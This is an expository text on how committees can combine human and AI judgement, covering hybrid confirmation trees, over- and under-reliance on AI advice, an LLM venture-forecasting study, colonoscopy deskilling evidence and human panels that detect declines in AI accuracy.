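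Over time, the records would give better evidence of influence than Spiro could get from Metaculus, because they would show what each member thought before and after seeing a particular forecast. If the committee chose at random which questions to put to the AI, it could also compare its own accuracy with and without the AI's advice.

Recording forecasts first can't undo earlier influence. A member who asked ChatGPT about the tram the night before will write down a forecast that looks like her own. A member who read a newspaper article based on a chatbot's answer may do the same.

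## Keeping human judgement independent of AI advice

Recording members' forecasts before anyone consults the AI preserves their own judgement, but the group still has to turn that judgement and the AI's into one decision. Usually, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with an alternative in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging.

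In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person also answers without advice, and her answer is final. Suppose one member of a finance committee expects a tram line to open on time and the AI doesn't. A second member then answers the question, and the committee adopts her view.

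### Ten sets of earlier judgements

Berger and colleagues tested the confirmation tree on ten existing datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, looking for lesions in the bowel, judging whether videos and news headlines were fake, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Each dataset included judgements made with and without AI advice. For each case, the researchers paired people who had judged without advice, added the AI's answer, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received advice.

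The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points on average. It also beat advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, did about as well in two and did worse in three. Those three all came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person brought in to settle a disagreement was practically guessing.

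The least accurate third of people gained most from the tree, which beat AI advice by 8 points for them and by 1.9 points for the most accurate third. But when the second person came from the least accurate third, the tree did slightly worse than advice. An organisation with one excellent judge should therefore have that person judge second, seeing only the disputed cases.

### Why people made poor use of advice

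The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how each method handled those disagreements.

| | Person who received advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | Adopted its answer 34% of the time | Chose the same answer 71% of the time |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | Rejected its answer 80% of the time | Rejected its answer 47% of the time |

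Researchers call ignoring good advice under-reliance and following bad advice over-reliance. People in these studies mostly kept their own answer whether the AI was right or wrong, so under-reliance did more harm. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend. Based on the table, she gained about 7.8 points when the AI was right and lost about 4.3 when it was wrong. Her net gain of 3.5 points is fairly close to the measured average.

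When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If people had behaved the same way but the AI had been right in less than about 53% of cases, advice would have been the better method.

These results don't show that automation bias is rare. Berger and colleagues expect people to defer more when they are short of time or know that the AI usually does better than they do. A committee with a very accurate AI forecaster would know this.

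### The formula and its assumption

If each person is right with probability $p_H$ and the AI with probability $p_A$, the tree is right with probability

$$p_Hp_A+p_H(1-p_A)p_H+(1-p_H)p_Ap_H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is

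$$0.56+0.098+0.168=0.826$$

The tree is right 82.6% of the time, while a majority of three people would be right 78.4% of the time. A person who used advice the way people in the table did would be right only about 75% of the time, less often than the AI deciding alone.

In this example, the tree needs a second person in 38% of cases, an average of 1.38 people per decision. A three-person vote needs an average of 2.42, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree. In the ten datasets, the tree needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. It therefore takes fewer people per decision than a human majority vote, but more than giving one person advice.

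The formula assumes that everyone's errors are independent. If they were, a second person who is right 70% of the time would reject a wrong AI answer 70% of the time. In the real data, the second person did so only 47% of the time, probably because a case that misleads the AI and one person tends to mislead other people too.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested the method on six datasets. Two were about geopolitical forecasting, and one of those contained 422 questions from ForecastBench. In every dataset, the tree beat majorities of three to 15 people but did worse than the AI alone. In the example above, the tree beats the AI by 2.6 points, an advantage that shared errors could easily remove.

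The tree does give a group some control over which mistakes it makes. Suppose the tram committee mainly wants to avoid hiring drivers before the line is ready. It can set the AI to answer "late" unless it estimates at least a 90% chance of an on-time opening. On most questions, the group will then answer "on time" only if both people support that answer. An ordinary majority vote doesn't have a setting like this.

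For forecasts, the tree treats a probability of 51% the same as one of 95%, so it suits a committee that only needs to know whether a probability is above some threshold. A committee that needs the probability itself would do better to average forecasts that its members recorded separately.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on existing data, not in a working institution. People may behave differently once they know how it works. The first person may take less care if she expects someone else to catch her mistakes, and the second will know that the case is disputed as soon as someone asks her. The institution would also have to stop both from consulting a chatbot, which would be hard if they worked from home.

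### When adding a person lowers accuracy

If the AI alone beats the tree, the obvious response is to remove the people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), gives the strongest evidence for doing so. The researchers asked language models and people to predict which of 30 technology ventures on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter would raise the most money. The ventures were still raising funds, so neither group could look up the answer, and the researchers published the predictions before the results came in.

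Each model compared every pair of the 30 ventures in both orders, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business school training ranked all 30 ventures on paper while being filmed. Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. The table gives the correlation between each predicted ranking and the real one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

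| Forecaster | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |

Adding the best human to the best model made the forecast worse. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which an organisation adds human judgement to a system that is already much better than people, and so introduces mostly noise.

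With only 30 ventures, the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 may well be chance. Even the much larger gap between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, which left out the campaign pages' pictures and design, and an investor might have learned something from those that the models missed. The managers did much better by another measure. Their five favourite ventures raised 85% as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50% for the best investor's favourites. They ranked the mediocre ventures badly but recognised most of the big successes, which is what matters to someone choosing investments.

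The combination was also simple, and a weaker judge can still help if she gets less weight. Suppose an AI system's estimates of the tram's delay are typically wrong by 10 weeks, a committee member's are typically wrong by 20, and their errors are uncorrelated. A plain average of the two is typically wrong by about 11 weeks, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI 80% of the weight reduces the error to about 9 weeks. To choose good weights, though, the committee needs a record of how accurate the AI and the member have each been. If her errors are correlated strongly enough with the AI's, her best weight falls to zero.

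### What the people are for

A group that keeps people in the process to improve accuracy should be willing to drop them when past results show that they make its decisions worse. The best AI forecasters already match superforecasters on short-term questions with clear answers, so an ordinary committee member may have little to add on those questions unless she knows something that isn't online.

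Accountability is another reason to keep human judgement independent, and Berger and colleagues rely on it heavily. Their method ensures that at least one person has reached the final answer by her own judgement, so she can explain it to the people it affects. Someone who merely approves the AI's answer can't honestly do that. Accountability may justify losing some accuracy. If a process run by people is right 78% of the time and the AI 80%, keeping the people means 20 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. A city might accept that when deciding whether to stop someone's benefits, because the person affected can then question the official who decided, but it would make less sense for forecasts of how many people will use a tram.

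A city could hold an official responsible for choosing an AI forecaster, testing it and switching it off when necessary, so accountability doesn't always require a person to judge each case.

That official would need a way to tell when the system had failed, and people who could take over. The need for such a backup seems the best reason to keep human judgement where AI is more accurate. The people can be less accurate than the AI on an ordinary day, as long as they are reasonably good when the supplier withdraws the model, an update makes it worse, or events turn out unlike anything in its training data.

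The confirmation tree is less suited to this purpose than to improving accuracy. It can't catch an error that the first person shares with the AI, and the second person catches only about half of the rest. Its records are still useful because they contain people's unaided answers. If the first person and the AI begin to disagree much more often than usual, something has probably changed.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

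People can only serve as a backup if they keep their skill. The best-known evidence that they may lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The clinics then used it on some days but not others.

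The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the effect.

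This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see many more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unmeasured ways. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those high rates were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't fall.

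Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. AI assistance raised detection in many randomised trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less careful even when using the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Replying to a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), which had the same title as the study, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as generating a hypothesis, not settling it.

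A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
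|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only clear change was that AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The Polish study had estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian confidence intervals for both groups exclude a lasting fall that large, although the two studies measured different things. A smaller loss is still possible, and the experience that the inexperienced doctors gained during the trial, which lasted more than three years, may have hidden one in their group.

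Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors had become less attentive rather than less able, and would recover with time. That is reassuring about a long interruption but less so about a sudden one, because the first few decisions after the AI failed would suffer most.

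There is little other direct evidence of deskilling, even in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found it only in the Polish study. A Japanese team found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out.

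None of these studies measured whether people who use AI forecasts become worse forecasters, or whether citizens with AI delegates become worse at judging policies. The effect could be larger for citizens, who may vote only once a year, than for doctors, who examine patients every week. But many citizens have little skill at judging policies to begin with, and the greater risk for them may be never acquiring it. Berger and colleagues cite early research in education suggesting that students learn less when they use AI as a crutch, though other studies found better results when people tried to solve a problem themselves first.

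### Judging before seeing advice

Having people record their own answers before they see the AI's is the easiest safeguard to put in place, and it fits the research on learning. But letting them revise those answers afterwards loses much of the benefit. In the deepfake and rearrest studies that Berger and colleagues reused, participants answered first and then saw the AI's view, and in all ten datasets people tended to stick to their own answer when the AI was right. The group should therefore combine the recorded answers by a fixed rule, or send disagreements to a second person.

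People may also put less effort into a first answer if they know an AI will check it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI support. Scoring each member's first answer separately would give members a reason to take it seriously. It would also reveal members who had consulted a chatbot beforehand, if their answers became suspiciously similar to the chatbot's.

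### Regular unaided practice

Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separately measure doctors' performance with and without it. They distinguish losing a skill from reallocating it. A doctor whose AI finds growths reliably may spend more time deciding which ones are dangerous. Similarly, a committee that stops estimating delays might spend the time planning for them. They consider such reallocation harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills it would need if the AI failed or misled people. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* also includes requirements for maintaining competence.

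Practice alone may not be enough. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors still performed 47% of colonoscopies without it. If the decline was real, that much practice didn't prevent it. Doctors probably also need feedback, such as a later check on what they missed.

Forecasters can get that feedback more easily than doctors, and without risking a worse decision. The committee can hide the AI's forecast until members have made their own, base the decision on the AI's forecast, and score all the forecasts once the outcome is known. Voters rarely get such a clear result. A citizen could still judge a few bills before looking at her AI delegate's votes and ask it to explain any differences, but nobody can score her judgement where the disagreement is about values.

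Detecting a loss of skill takes a lot of data. To be reasonably sure of noticing a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, a group would need about 350 unaided judgements from before the fall and 350 from after it. Nine committee members could produce each set by answering 40 questions apiece, but they would need more questions if they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Human panels as a check

A group can also keep a small panel that never uses the AI and answers a random sample of the same questions. The panel's answers show how well people would do if they had to take over from the AI. They can also give an early warning on long-term questions, whose outcomes could take decades to arrive.

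Suppose a panel of three people, each right 70% of the time, decides by majority, and the AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are all independent, the panel and the AI will disagree on about 33% of questions. If an update cuts the AI's accuracy to 60%, they will disagree on about 44%. Even if the panel knew the usual disagreement rate exactly, it would need about 140 questions to be reasonably sure of noticing that rise. If the AI's accuracy fell to 30%, the disagreement rate would be about 61%, and about 20 questions would be enough. A panel can therefore catch a serious failure fairly quickly but may miss a gradual decline for a long time.

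It will also miss errors that people and the AI share. A rise in disagreement doesn't show which side has got worse, so the committee would have to examine the disputed questions, preferably with someone from neither side. A city or a pension fund can afford to pay three people to answer 20 questions a month, but a small club probably can't. It might do better to record its members' first answers and occasionally decide something without the AI.
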